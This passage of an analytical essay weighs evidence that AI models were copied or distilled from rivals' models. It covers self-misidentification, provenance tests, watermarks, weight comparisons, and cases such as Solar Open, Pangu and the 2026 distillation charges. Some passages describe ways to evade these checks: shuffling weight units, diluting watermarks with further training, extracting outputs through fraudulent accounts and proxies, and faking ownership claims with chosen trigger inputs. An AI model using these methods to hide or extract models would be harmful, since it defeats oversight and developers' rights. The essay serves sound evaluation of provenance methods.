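Better evidence comes from OLMo-3, an American open model whose training text outsiders can search. ChatGPT appears in that text 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that before any instruction training, the 32-billion-weight version gave its name as GPT in 25.6% of answers and as Claude in 4.0%. After the researchers trained it on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, it identified itself as GPT 45.5% of the time, although nobody had taught it to do this.

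Researchers trained a model on Claude's answers to a set of questions, after removing every answer that mentioned an AI model or company. The model then said it was Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% when it was trained on human-written answers. Most likely, the model had already learned from web text what Claude's writing looks like and what name goes with it. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in caveman English, nearly all of the effect disappeared in two of the three models they tried.

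This result helps both sides of a dispute. In the experiment, deleting the name "Claude" from the answers was not enough to hide their source. This weakens the argument that a model using the name must have picked it up innocently because a distiller would have replaced it. But 1,000 answers were enough to produce the effect, so a model that says it is Claude could have learned from a tiny sample, and its claim is no evidence of distillation on an industrial scale. The researchers call answers to identity questions weak evidence. They ran each setup only once and tested 22 questions, so small differences in their results may be noise.

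Many models misstate their identity:

- Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found the problem in 7 of 27 models. An earlier case was Spark, a model by the Chinese company iFlytek, which said that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Baidu's Wenxin.
- *Just Ask* (2026) found 11 of 41 models naming the wrong developer. Four of them named Anthropic, and those came from the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect.
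- *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models with general questions and greetings, and more than a third gave another model's name at least once.

Li and colleagues found that the confused models' outputs differed widely and concluded that the cause was hallucination (confident invention), not reuse. This conclusion is too strong because, although different outputs are good evidence that one model is not a lightly changed copy of another, a model trained partly on another model's answers could still mostly answer differently.

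American models also get their names wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified itself as ChatGPT or DeepSeek when asked in Chinese for the 102-model survey. On ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a site that tests models' answers, Claude Opus 4.8 identified itself correctly every time in English but only 67.3% of the time in Simplified Chinese. Few people would conclude that Anthropic had stolen a Chinese model, since Chinese web pages are full of DeepSeek's answers. An accuser who accepts that explanation for Claude needs a reason to reject it for other models.

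A model's claim to be Claude is weaker evidence of distillation the more often independently built models make the same claim. Suppose that 60% of models distilled from Claude would sometimes make it, and that 10% of independently built models would, which is roughly the share in *Just Ask*. The likelihood ratio is 6, which raises a 10% prior probability of distillation to 40%. If 20% of independently built models would make the claim, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 25%. The real rate is uncertain because nobody knows which of the four models in *Just Ask* had learned from Claude's outputs. If all four had, the rate among independently built models might be close to zero and the claim would be strong evidence.

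If a model doesn't claim to be another developer's, that proves even less, because its own developer can train the claim away. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, hiding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures. The models directly gave a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. That share fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused these drops, but they didn't test this. The answers of a single version can also change. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3, whose origin was also disputed, said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs, and in none of 40 runs three days later. A customer therefore can't rely on a model's correct name as proof of where it came from.

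### Lawful descent and mixed ancestry

A model may also resemble another because its developer lawfully built it on an open-weight release. The developer may have fine-tuned the release, meaning trained it further on new material, or merged several models of the same design by averaging or recombining their weights. Chinese companies made 41% of the models that people download from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing models, according to The Wire China, so an American or European product built on a Chinese model is not unusual.

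Surveys of models that misidentify their developer mix wrong answers with nearly correct ones. *Just Ask* counts a model from the German firm TNG among those that wrongly named DeepSeek as their developer. TNG is known for models assembled from DeepSeek's open-weight releases, and for a model like that, "DeepSeek" is close to the right answer.

In March 2026, the American company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2. A developer testing Cursor's service noticed an internal model name beginning with "kimi-k2p5" in its replies. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post, recounts how the head of pretraining at Moonshot, which makes Kimi, then analyzed Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. It was identical to Kimi's, and he said publicly that Composer 2 was almost certainly a further-trained version of Kimi. The evidence was strong and he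 was right, but a charge of theft based on it would have been false. The same day, Moonshot congratulated Cursor on the launch and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Whether the reuse is lawful depends on the licence, and licences differ even within one model family. Kimi K2's licence requires products above a certain size to display the model's name. Willison notes that the K3 licence goes further, requiring some large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A company could therefore use the same weights lawfully while it was small and break the licence as it grew, and testing the model would not reveal the breach.

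An identical tokenizer or closely matching weights are far more likely if one model was derived from the other than if the two were built independently, but they are evidence of theft only if the original was closed. If its developer never released the weights or licensed them to anyone, nobody could have lawfully derived a model from them, so a match is close to proof that somebody took them.

A model can also pick up another model's traits indirectly, through a third developer's model. Users noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs to fine-tune its first model, Inkling. A developer that does this could end up with Claude's habits in its model without ever having sent Claude a request. The trait does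 not always transfer, however. When the researchers who tuned OLMo-3 on Claude's answers did the same with Inkling, it did not start calling itself Claude. If the upstream developer got the trait by breaking Anthropic's terms, a downstream model is partly a product of that breach, but its developer would not have broken a pledge against knowingly supporting theft.

### Published methods and parallel invention

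Developers publish many of their methods, and their rivals read them. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* describes the model's architecture as similar to that of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had published that design, and anyone could use it without permission. DeepSeek's R1 paper also explained how to train a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and Scientific American quotes a judgment that almost all work of that kind in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. A rival is about as likely to use a published method without a secret leak as with one, so its use is little evidence of theft (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

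Shared code can also make an independently built model look stolen. Ko's fallback argument was that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code without credit. Upstage answered that Zhipu had never released its training code. Digital Today reports that Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase in the software that runs its model, as the codebase's licence allows, and that it updated its notice to cite the source accurately. Failing to credit code properly is a fault, but a much less serious one than copying a model.

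Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. An engineer who has learned which approaches fail can save a new employer months of work. The law generally lets people use their skill and experience wherever they go, but forbids them to take files or disclose trade secrets. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If a rival hires ten of a company's researchers and the rival's next model improves in the same way the company's did, the researchers may have stolen secrets or only used their experience, and one would expect the resemblance in either case.

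Developers can also reach the same idea separately. Isaac Newton's supporters accused Gottfried Leibniz of stealing the calculus, but historians now think each man invented it independently. In one week of January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each described a reasoning model that had learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. A few months earlier, OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, without explaining how. Knowing that something works helps other developers choose which experiments to run. Near-simultaneous releases are therefore common in a field where many laboratories have similar chips, read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks.

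A shared method is stronger evidence of copying when it includes arbitrary choices. Two teams might both discover that a model learns better when they lower the learning rate gradually, because it is true. They are much less likely to choose the same odd value for a setting that hardly matters, or to misspell the same variable name. An accuser who finds such a detail still needs to check that it never appeared in a paper, a public code repository or a conference talk.

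### Mistakes that nobody else would make

A 2024 plagiarism case shows what strong evidence of derivation looks like. A team of Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, and social media users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Llama3-V used the same tokenizer, including special symbols that ModelBest had just invented, and its code had some variables renamed. The decisive evidence, reported in TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), was that Llama3-V could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts from China's Warring States period, and made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model.

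In Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, explains that the team had scanned the slips and labelled them character by character over several months, and had never published the data. An independent team could not have trained on those labels. Even if it had found other examples of the script, it would have had no particular reason to misread the same characters in the same way. Two members of the Stanford team apologized. ModelBest had released its model openly, so they had not broken into anything, but they had presented someone else's work as their own.

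The errors were strong evidence because they were arbitrary and unpublished. Mistakes on popular exam questions are usually neither. The wrong answer may be tempting or common on the web, so many models will choose it. Suppose independently built models would give the same wrong reading of an obscure character 10% of the time, because some characters look alike, and a copy would do so 90% of the time. Five matches in a row then have a likelihood ratio of about 59,000. If independently built models would agree 74% of the time, as with strong models on exam questions, the ratio is less than 3.

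A developer can plant such mistakes deliberately. Mapmakers have long drawn nonexistent streets so that they can recognize copies of their maps, and an AI provider could give harmless but unusual wrong answers to accounts it suspects of copying its model. Like a watermark, such an answer can end up in an honest developer's web data once somebody posts it online. The accuser therefore has to check whether the answer was already public when the accused developer collected its data, as well as how rare it is now.

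### Four ways to end up saying "I am Claude"

A company might release a new open-weight model that says it is Claude in one conversation out of ten. This could happen in three lawful ways and one unlawful way.

| Route | What else the accuser should find |
|---|---|
| Lawful: the company's web crawl collected pages where people had posted Claude's answers | Before instruction training, the model also gives the names of ChatGPT and other assistants. It tends to name older versions of Claude, and the claim varies by language. The pages are in the crawl. |
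| Lawful: the company trained on the outputs of another developer's open-weight model, within its licence | The other model also says that it is Claude. The new model shares that model's habits, including some that Claude lacks. |
| Lawful: software around the model instructs it to act as Claude | The claim disappears when someone else runs the weights without those instructions. |
| Unlawful: the company collected Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts and trained on them | Anthropic's records tie the accounts to the company. The model repeats peculiar answers that Claude gave only to those accounts. |

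Instructions can change which identity a model claims, and they are easy to overlook. In the study of Kimi K3, models accepted a false identity from a one-line instruction at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations of model and identity. The survey of 102 models left out 25 others because every service that offered them added hidden instructions. When an outsider queries a model through such a service, the answers may reflect those instructions.

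All four routes can produce the claim, so the claim alone can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose the accuser initially assigns a probability of 50% to the web route, 15% to the other developer, 5% to the instructions and 30% to the fraudulent accounts. It then finds that the new model repeats a wrong answer that Claude gave only to suspicious accounts. Say this would happen half the time if the company had run the accounts, one time in a thousand if it had only crawled the web, and one time in twenty if it had trained on another developer's model, since that developer might have run the accounts. The instructions could not produce it. The probability of the unlawful route, the fraudulent accounts, rises to about 95%. Nearly all of the remaining 5% is the probability that the company is innocent and its model learned the answer from another developer's model.

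To rule that out, the accuser needs to know who ran the accounts. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected used proxy services, which relay other people's requests and hide where they come from. A data broker could also have run the accounts and sold the answers to a company that never asked how the broker got them. In that case the model derives from Claude's outputs, and somebody committed fraud to get them, but it would be false to accuse the model's developer of the theft.

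## How often tests of model origin blame the wrong developer

An accuser can run a provenance test instead of relying on a vague impression of resemblance. The test's false-positive rate, the share of independent models it flags, matters most to an innocent developer. Researchers can estimate this rate precisely for some tests and hardly at all for others, depending mostly on whether the tester sees the suspect model's answers, weights or training records.

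### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester sends thousands of short random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a group of unrelated "control" models, avoiding prompts like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way. The tester then compares the next token (a word or part of a word) that each model chooses. If the suspect agrees with one possible parent significantly more often than with every other model, the tester names that parent.

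The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, about 100 larger and 531 smaller. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the flags were right, and the tester caught 80% to 90% of the derived models.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how many models in the sample were derived from another model, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Of the 531 smaller models, 383 were derived. With 2,000 prompts, 92% of the tester's flags on that set were correct, and it caught 77% of the derived models. Assuming one run per model, that is about 295 correct flags and 26 wrong ones. The false-positive rate was about 17% if all 26 wrong flags fell on the 148 models that weren't derived, and zero if they all fell on derived models and named the wrong parent.

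An accuser would usually test a suspect model against its own, which is easier than searching a list of possible parents. When Nikolić and colleagues named the parent in advance, nearly 100% of the flags were correct, and the test missed about as many derived models as it did when searching a list.

The test's 5% significance level covers only the chance of drawing unrepresentative prompts, so the share of independent models it flags may not be 5%. Two independent medical models that learned from similar textbooks agree more than a random pair does, and extra prompts make that agreement easier to detect. On the smaller models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derived models caught from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 95% to 92%.

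The choice of control models matters even more. With four controls picked at random, 55% of flags were right among the larger models and fewer than 10% among the smaller ones, which included many specialized models. If all the controls are general-purpose models, two independent coding models will look as if one was derived from the other. To judge a flag, an outsider needs to know which controls the accuser used and whether it chose them before seeing the results.

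### Finding a distilled model's teacher

A distilled model usually starts from different weights and may agree with its teacher much less than a copy would. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two sets of prompts to train four small models on answers from three larger ones, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. Of the resulting students, they kept the 19 that improved and tried to identify each one's teacher from four candidates.

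One obvious method, choosing the candidate whose answers are most probable under the student model, was right for two of Llama's seven students and none of the other twelve, which is worse than guessing. Some teachers write text that any model can predict easily, so the method favors them even when they didn't teach the student. Another measure, similarity of meaning, identified all seven of Llama's students but none of GPT-OSS's six. An accuser who had tested that measure only on Llama's students would have wrongly concluded that it was always right.

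Rawat and colleagues got all 19 right by adding a reference, an earlier version of the student from before the suspected distillation. For each candidate teacher they calculated

score = (reference's surprise at the teacher's answers) − (student's surprise at the same answers)

where surprise is the average negative log-probability per token. Subtracting the reference cancels out whatever made one teacher's text easier to predict in the first place.

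Picking a model's teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether it had one. Rawat and colleagues conclude that a model had a teacher only if the same candidate beats the runner-up by a clear margin on two separate sets of prompts. They studied students with a single teacher, distilled in the last stage of training. Their method needs the suspect model's word probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model. A laboratory's first model has no earlier version, and a later model's predecessor may already have learned from the same teacher.

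Even when a test correctly identifies a model's source, the developer may have done nothing wrong. DeepSeek's R1 was the method's best match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows distillation.

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) estimates the error rate more directly. The accuser trains "shadow" models, some distilled from its own model and some independent, scores them all, and sets the cut-off so that few independent ones would pass it. In the study, the two groups' scores did not overlap. But the error rate holds only for suspects that resemble the accuser's independent shadows. If rivals' models were trained on much more of the accuser's text from the web than the shadows were, the test will wrongly flag more of them than the accuser expects.

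### What a watermark would prove

A provider can also watermark its answers by using a secret key to steer the model's choice among suitable words. The resulting pattern looks random to anyone without the key. A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the pattern.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, developed a way to find this trace from the suspect's answers alone:

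- The accuser collects the suspect's answers to a set of prompts. It also has its own model answer other prompts, once under the real key and once under each of, say, 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public.
- It turns each collection of answers into a direction, namely the way a small separate model's weights would have to move to make those answers more likely.
- It removes the parts of these directions that unmarked models have in common, since they reflect the subject matter and the ordinary way of answering.
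- It measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction lines up with the direction for each key, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

The probability of so high a rank by chance is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the suspect model never learned from marked text, the real key is just one of 1,000 random keys and ranks first one time in 1,000. Shared data and shared design don't raise that rate, because they affect all 1,000 keys alike. This is a big advantage over tests that compare answers directly.

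Chang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 students of one teacher model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the watermark was easiest to find and 45% when it was hardest. An earlier detector found 29% and 1.3%. In the hardest case, a positive result from the new method has a likelihood ratio of 450, which would raise a 10% prior probability that a model is a student to 98%. The earlier detector's ratio of 13 would raise it only to 59%.

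The false-positive rate of one in a thousand holds only if the accuser doesn't run many tests and report only the most incriminating one. An accuser who tests the suspect's answers in ten subjects, such as mathematics, law and coding, and reports only the strongest result has a false-positive rate of about 1%. An accuser who keeps trying keys can always find one that matches, so accusers should register their key with a third party before the suspect's model is released.

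A genuine hit shows that the suspect model learned from text marked with that key, but not who collected the text. An honest developer may have picked it up from the web. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text only from Claude models released since August 2026, so its watermark can't be evidence of any earlier distillation or support the Treasury Secretary's July statement about watermarks.

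Finding no trace proves little, since even the new method missed between a fifth and more than half of the students. Compressing a student or training it further with rewards for correct answers didn't hide the trace, but further training on unmarked text can hide it from a tester who sees only the student's answers. Chang and colleagues worked mainly with mathematical reasoning, and their students had at most 8.2 billion weights, so the rates could be quite different for a leading model trained on data from many sources.

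### Comparing weights

Comparing the models' weights gives a much sharper test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. A model fine-tuned from another keeps the original order.

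In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a match between two models is by chance. For each unit in one model, they find the most similar unit in the other and check whether the two are in the same position. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. The probability was below one in 10^300 for all 69 related pairs. The 141 unrelated pairs had probabilities spread from 0 to 1, as chance predicts.

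The error count on 141 pairs can't by itself rule out a false-positive rate of 2%. The mathematical evidence is stronger. If the accuser trained its own model in the usual way, the test's probabilities are exact, whatever the other developer did and whatever data either of them used. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four stages of training and four versions of the test, the lowest of the 16 probabilities was 0.027. An accuser with a 5% cut-off would have flagged that result, but one such result in 16 attempts is unremarkable. Real copies score so far below any ordinary cut-off that the accuser can set a very strict one and still catch them.

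Comparing the same models' next-word predictions worked much worse. CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, made predictions less like Llama 2's than the independently trained Amber did.

The test still identified Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after heavy further training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own. A thief could defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches the units in two different ways and checks that the matches agree. The second version also works on models of different designs and can show which layers of one model came from another. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

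The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so the match is not evidence of theft.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent, because its training began from its own random numbers. A text watermark instead misses copied weights. The provider's servers add the mark when they choose words, so a thief who runs the weights on other machines produces unmarked text.

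| What the developer did | Weight comparison | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Copied closed weights and trained them further | Match | No mark |
| Distilled marked answers collected through false accounts | No match | Mark |
| Trained on web pages where people had posted marked answers | No match | Possibly a mark |
| Built on an open-weight model within its licence | Match | No mark |
| Used stolen training secrets | No match | No mark |

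An accuser can also use its own training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of whether another model, or even a piece of text, is independent of the accuser's model. The tests rely on traces that training examples leave in a model, so the accuser needs its training data to run them. Rivals and the public can't repeat the tests unless the accuser discloses that data, which it may refuse to do because of copyright lawsuits or competition.

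### When the accuser cheats

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied an accuser who knows that the suspect is innocent, unlike the honest but possibly mistaken accusers discussed so far.

Some schemes settle ownership with a trigger set, a collection of inputs on which the owner's model gives peculiar answers. With a model watermark, the owner trains these answers into the model. (A text watermark is instead placed in the model's output.) With a fingerprint, the owner looks for peculiar answers that the model already gives. The owner registers the trigger set with a timestamp. If a rival's model later gives the same answers often enough, a judge concludes that it is a copy.

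A dishonest accuser can exploit these tests because it chooses the inputs. Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same specially altered pictures, so the accuser can register failures that many models share and claim they are unique to its own model. Timestamping the registration doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can register the failures before the innocent model exists and without knowing anything about its design.

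Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and found this structure in all of them. They tested five well-known ones on image-recognition models, and false claims succeeded under all five. False claims also succeeded against the model behind Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image service.

The judge can make false claims harder by raising the threshold for a match. It could train several independent models and use their highest score, but this threshold is low enough that an innocent model may exceed it even when the accuser is honest. It could instead make several copies and use their lowest score, which stops most false claims but lets a thief avoid detection by slightly altering the stolen model. Liu and colleagues think an average of the two groups is the most sensible choice in practice, but false claims still succeeded against that threshold.

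*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu et al., 2025) extended the attack to three methods that compare two models' outputs without looking for mistakes. A dishonest accuser can register very easy inputs, on which any competent model gives the same confident answer. On a set of dog photographs, one of these methods, ModelDiff, measured a distance of 0.131 between the accuser's model and an independent one. The attack reduced that distance to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies.

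Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable, but their figures are more mixed. After the attack, the independent model was closer to the accuser's model than the average copy was in three of six comparisons. With a method called Zest, it was further away in both comparisons, so whether it was wrongly identified as a copy would depend on the cut-off. The third method, SAC, hardly worked even for an honest accuser. On the dog photographs, before any attack, it put independent models at a distance of 0.080 and copies at 0.079.

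Under their proposed fix, the owner chooses a target signature, a string of +1s and −1s, and adjusts the test inputs until its own model's responses produce it. A suspect counts as a copy only if its responses come close to the same string. Easy inputs no longer work, because agreement between the two models isn't enough. In their experiments, the fix blocked every false claim, raised no false alarms on independent models, and still recognized every copy.

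An experiment with no false alarms doesn't prove that the rate is zero, since even 100 independent models tested without an error would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%. The scheme also needs a trusted registrar to hold the models and signatures and check the dates, and it isn't obvious whom an American and a Chinese company would both accept. The experiments shown were on image classifiers, so the scheme's reliability for large language models, especially distilled ones, is still unknown.

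Weight comparisons can have the same weakness if they depend on inputs. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on HuRef, a fingerprint that combines a language model's weights with input text. By searching for suitable text, the attacker raised the similarity of two unrelated models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and Meta's Llama2-7B, from 28% to 95% without changing either model. *SELF* avoids this by calculating its fingerprint from the weights alone. When a test needs inputs, a simple precaution is to have someone other than the accuser choose them after both models are fixed.

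### The charge against Solar Open

On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyun, the head of Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air. He made the accusation in good faith, but his test was flawed. Upstage had presented the model two days earlier, and the government was about to drop one of the five teams in its program. Upstage was also preparing to go public, according to KoreaTechDesk.

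Most reports put the cosine similarity Ko relied on at 96.8%. In a later correction, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI gives it as 0.99 and concedes that the weights' shared average can inflate it. After Sionic AI subtracted the averages, the correlation between Solar Open and GLM was about 0.01, compared with about 1.0 for a true derivative and about 0.02 for an unrelated model. Ko could have discovered the problem before posting by running his original measure on any unrelated pair of models as a control.

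About 70 people from industry and government attended Upstage's public session on January 2, and about 2,000 watched online. Chief executive Kim Sunghoon showed training logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), and curves of the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

Loss curves are good evidence because an untrained model starts with a much higher loss than a copied one. Solar Open has a vocabulary of about 196,000 tokens. An untrained model spreads its guesses evenly over all of them, which gives a loss of about 12.2 (the natural logarithm of 196,000). A model that started from GLM's weights would already predict text well, so its loss would start far lower. Upstage's curves began high and fell gradually, while the model's score on a standard knowledge test rose. This fits the science ministry's definition of a model built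 from scratch, which requires random starting weights and a training process that can be traced throughout.

Kim also answered a claim that Upstage had reused GLM's tokenizer. According to Digital Today, he said that GLM's vocabulary has about 150,000 entries and that the two models share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary. He said that tokenizers of the same family usually share more than 70%. Measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is higher, at 53%, but still well below 70%.

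Kim's 0.0004% figure for Upstage's model was the LayerNorm section's share of the weights, roughly 400,000 out of 100 billion. KoreaTechDesk incorrectly reported that only 0.0004% of the weights matched and that the other 99.9996% were "statistically unique". The size of the section Ko examined doesn't show whether the rest matches. Kim made a similar error when he said the figure showed that the rest was completely different, although the training records and the corrected correlations did support him.

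Asia Business Daily dates Ko's apology to January 3, and Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* dates it to January 2. They quote different words, so he may have made more than one statement. In Venture Square's version, he accepted that similar layer values are not enough to conclude that two models share weights. Digital Today also places his apology after Upstage's session. He had already deleted his original report. The ministry still planned to check the model again before the final evaluation. This was sensible, because an accuser can withdraw a charge over bad evidence even if nobody has shown the charge to be false.

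### Pangu Pro MoE and Llama3-V

In early July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE, released a few days earlier, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group calculated how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of a model, which gave a curve with one point per layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927.

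Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu from another company's model and said it had used some open-source code as the licences allowed. Critics of the analysis said the same measure gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused. If that's right, 0.927 is only a little unusual. The measure already subtracts the averages, so it doesn't have Ko's problem, but in many models the spread of the weights seems to change in a similar way from the early layers to the late ones. The measure therefore needed a comparison with many unrelated pairs as much as Ko's did.

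Huawei didn't open its training records as Upstage had, and HonestAGI didn't withdraw its claim. An anonymous post by somebody who said they worked on Pangu accused the team of relabelling Qwen models. The charge remains disputed. Both models' weights are public, so a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues, which allows for different designs, would be a much better way to settle it than arguing over 0.927. Even if the charge were true, Huawei wouldn't have stolen anything, because Alibaba released Qwen 2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone build on it. But it would have failed to give credit and misled people about its own model.

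The 2024 accusation against Llama3-V, a model by Stanford students, was true. It made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model when reading bamboo slips, and those mistakes came from unpublished data, so the accusers didn't need a finely tuned statistical baseline. The students who apologized took the model down, and nobody produced training records showing an independent origin.

In all three cases the accuser went public within days or weeks of the suspect model's release, before either side had much time to check. Only the Llama3-V accusers could show that the resemblance they had found was rare.

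### What let Upstage clear itself

Upstage had unusually favorable conditions for clearing its name. Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air were both open-weight, so outsiders could repeat the comparison, and several Korean researchers did their own analyses or publicly disputed Ko's. The alleged copying of weights would leave traces that could be checked. The company had kept its logs and checkpoints and could show them without revealing much of importance. Ko, an individual without government backing, was also willing to change his mind.

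The value of a clean test result depends on how often the test misses real copies. Suppose an observer thinks a charge is 50% likely to be true:

- An answer-comparison test that misses 20% of copies finds nothing. The probability of guilt falls to about 17%.
- The watermark test finds nothing in the hardest setting, where it misses 55% of students. The probability falls only to about 35%.
- A weight comparison finds nothing. Zhu and colleagues' test missed none of 69 related pairs, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 4%. Even at that rate, the probability falls to about 4%.

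These figures assume the suspect hasn't tried to fool the test. If a thief with a state's resources could have disguised a stolen model, a clean result gives an honest developer a weaker defense.

A state-backed Chinese laboratory accused by Washington may find it harder to do what Upstage did. Upstage was also partly state-backed, since it trained Solar Open on chips supplied through the government program, but it was answering to its own government and public. The Chinese laboratory would have to convince foreigners who already distrust the source of most of its records. Forging those records would take some work, because faked checkpoints would have to lead step by step from random weights to the released model, with losses that an inspector could recompute on text of the inspector's choosing. An inspector who also retrained the model between a few randomly chosen pairs of checkpoints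 would be hard to fool, but this requires access to the training data and a lot of computing.

An accuser that keeps its weights secret also makes its claim hard to check. GLM's weights were public, but those of the leading American models are not. If an American company said that its weights matched those of a Chinese model, neither outsiders nor the accused laboratory could repeat the comparison, even if the Chinese weights were public. The accuser would have to let a neutral party see its weights or ask everyone to trust its own test.

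A charge of distillation would be even harder to answer. Loss curves that start high prove that a model began from random weights, but a distilled model may also begin that way and learn from another model's answers later. To clear itself, the laboratory would have to show what it trained on at every stage, including data it bought from suppliers, and convince the inspector that nothing was missing. Upstage could use its records to answer Ko's accusation that it had started from somebody else's model, but those records could not have shown that none of its training text came from one.

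## The 2026 distillation charges against Chinese developers

In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, not of copying their weights. Training logs like Upstage's can't rule out distillation. Nobody has shown any of the accusations to be false, but the accusers have published little that an outsider could check.

### The complaints of February and April

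In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek but didn't publish any. OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in February 2026, according to The Next Web. On February 23, Anthropic made more detailed accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens. That is about one fifty-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion it reported using for the first stage of training DeepSeek-V3, too little to matter much at that stage. But Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring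 guide and write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Developers use such data in the last stages of training, when a few thousand good examples can noticeably change a model.

The complaint's strongest claim is that the access was unauthorized. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory using false accounts could hardly have thought it had permission.

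Anthropic's evidence about who ran the accounts is good for some companies and harder to judge for others. Shared payment methods and synchronized requests show that accounts were connected, but not who ran them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied on request data it had traced to particular staff, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same behavior. The accounts also came through proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic separated the two by the volume, repetition and subject of the prompts. This probably works well for most of the traffic, but the totals could include some requests that had nothing to do with the three companies.

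MiniMax's case comes closest to showing that a particular model was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and when Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. A company that only wanted to compare its product with a rival's would also try a new release quickly, but it wouldn't need millions of answers. Drawing the same conclusion about DeepSeek and Moonshot requires a larger inference.

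Anthropic did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering or supporting any of this. It also released no logs. The one prompt it printed was an approximation of those it had seen, so readers have to take the rest on trust from a company that competes with the accused, and that used the complaint to argue for export controls on chips. (In the spring it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which it said had run the largest campaign against Claude so far.)

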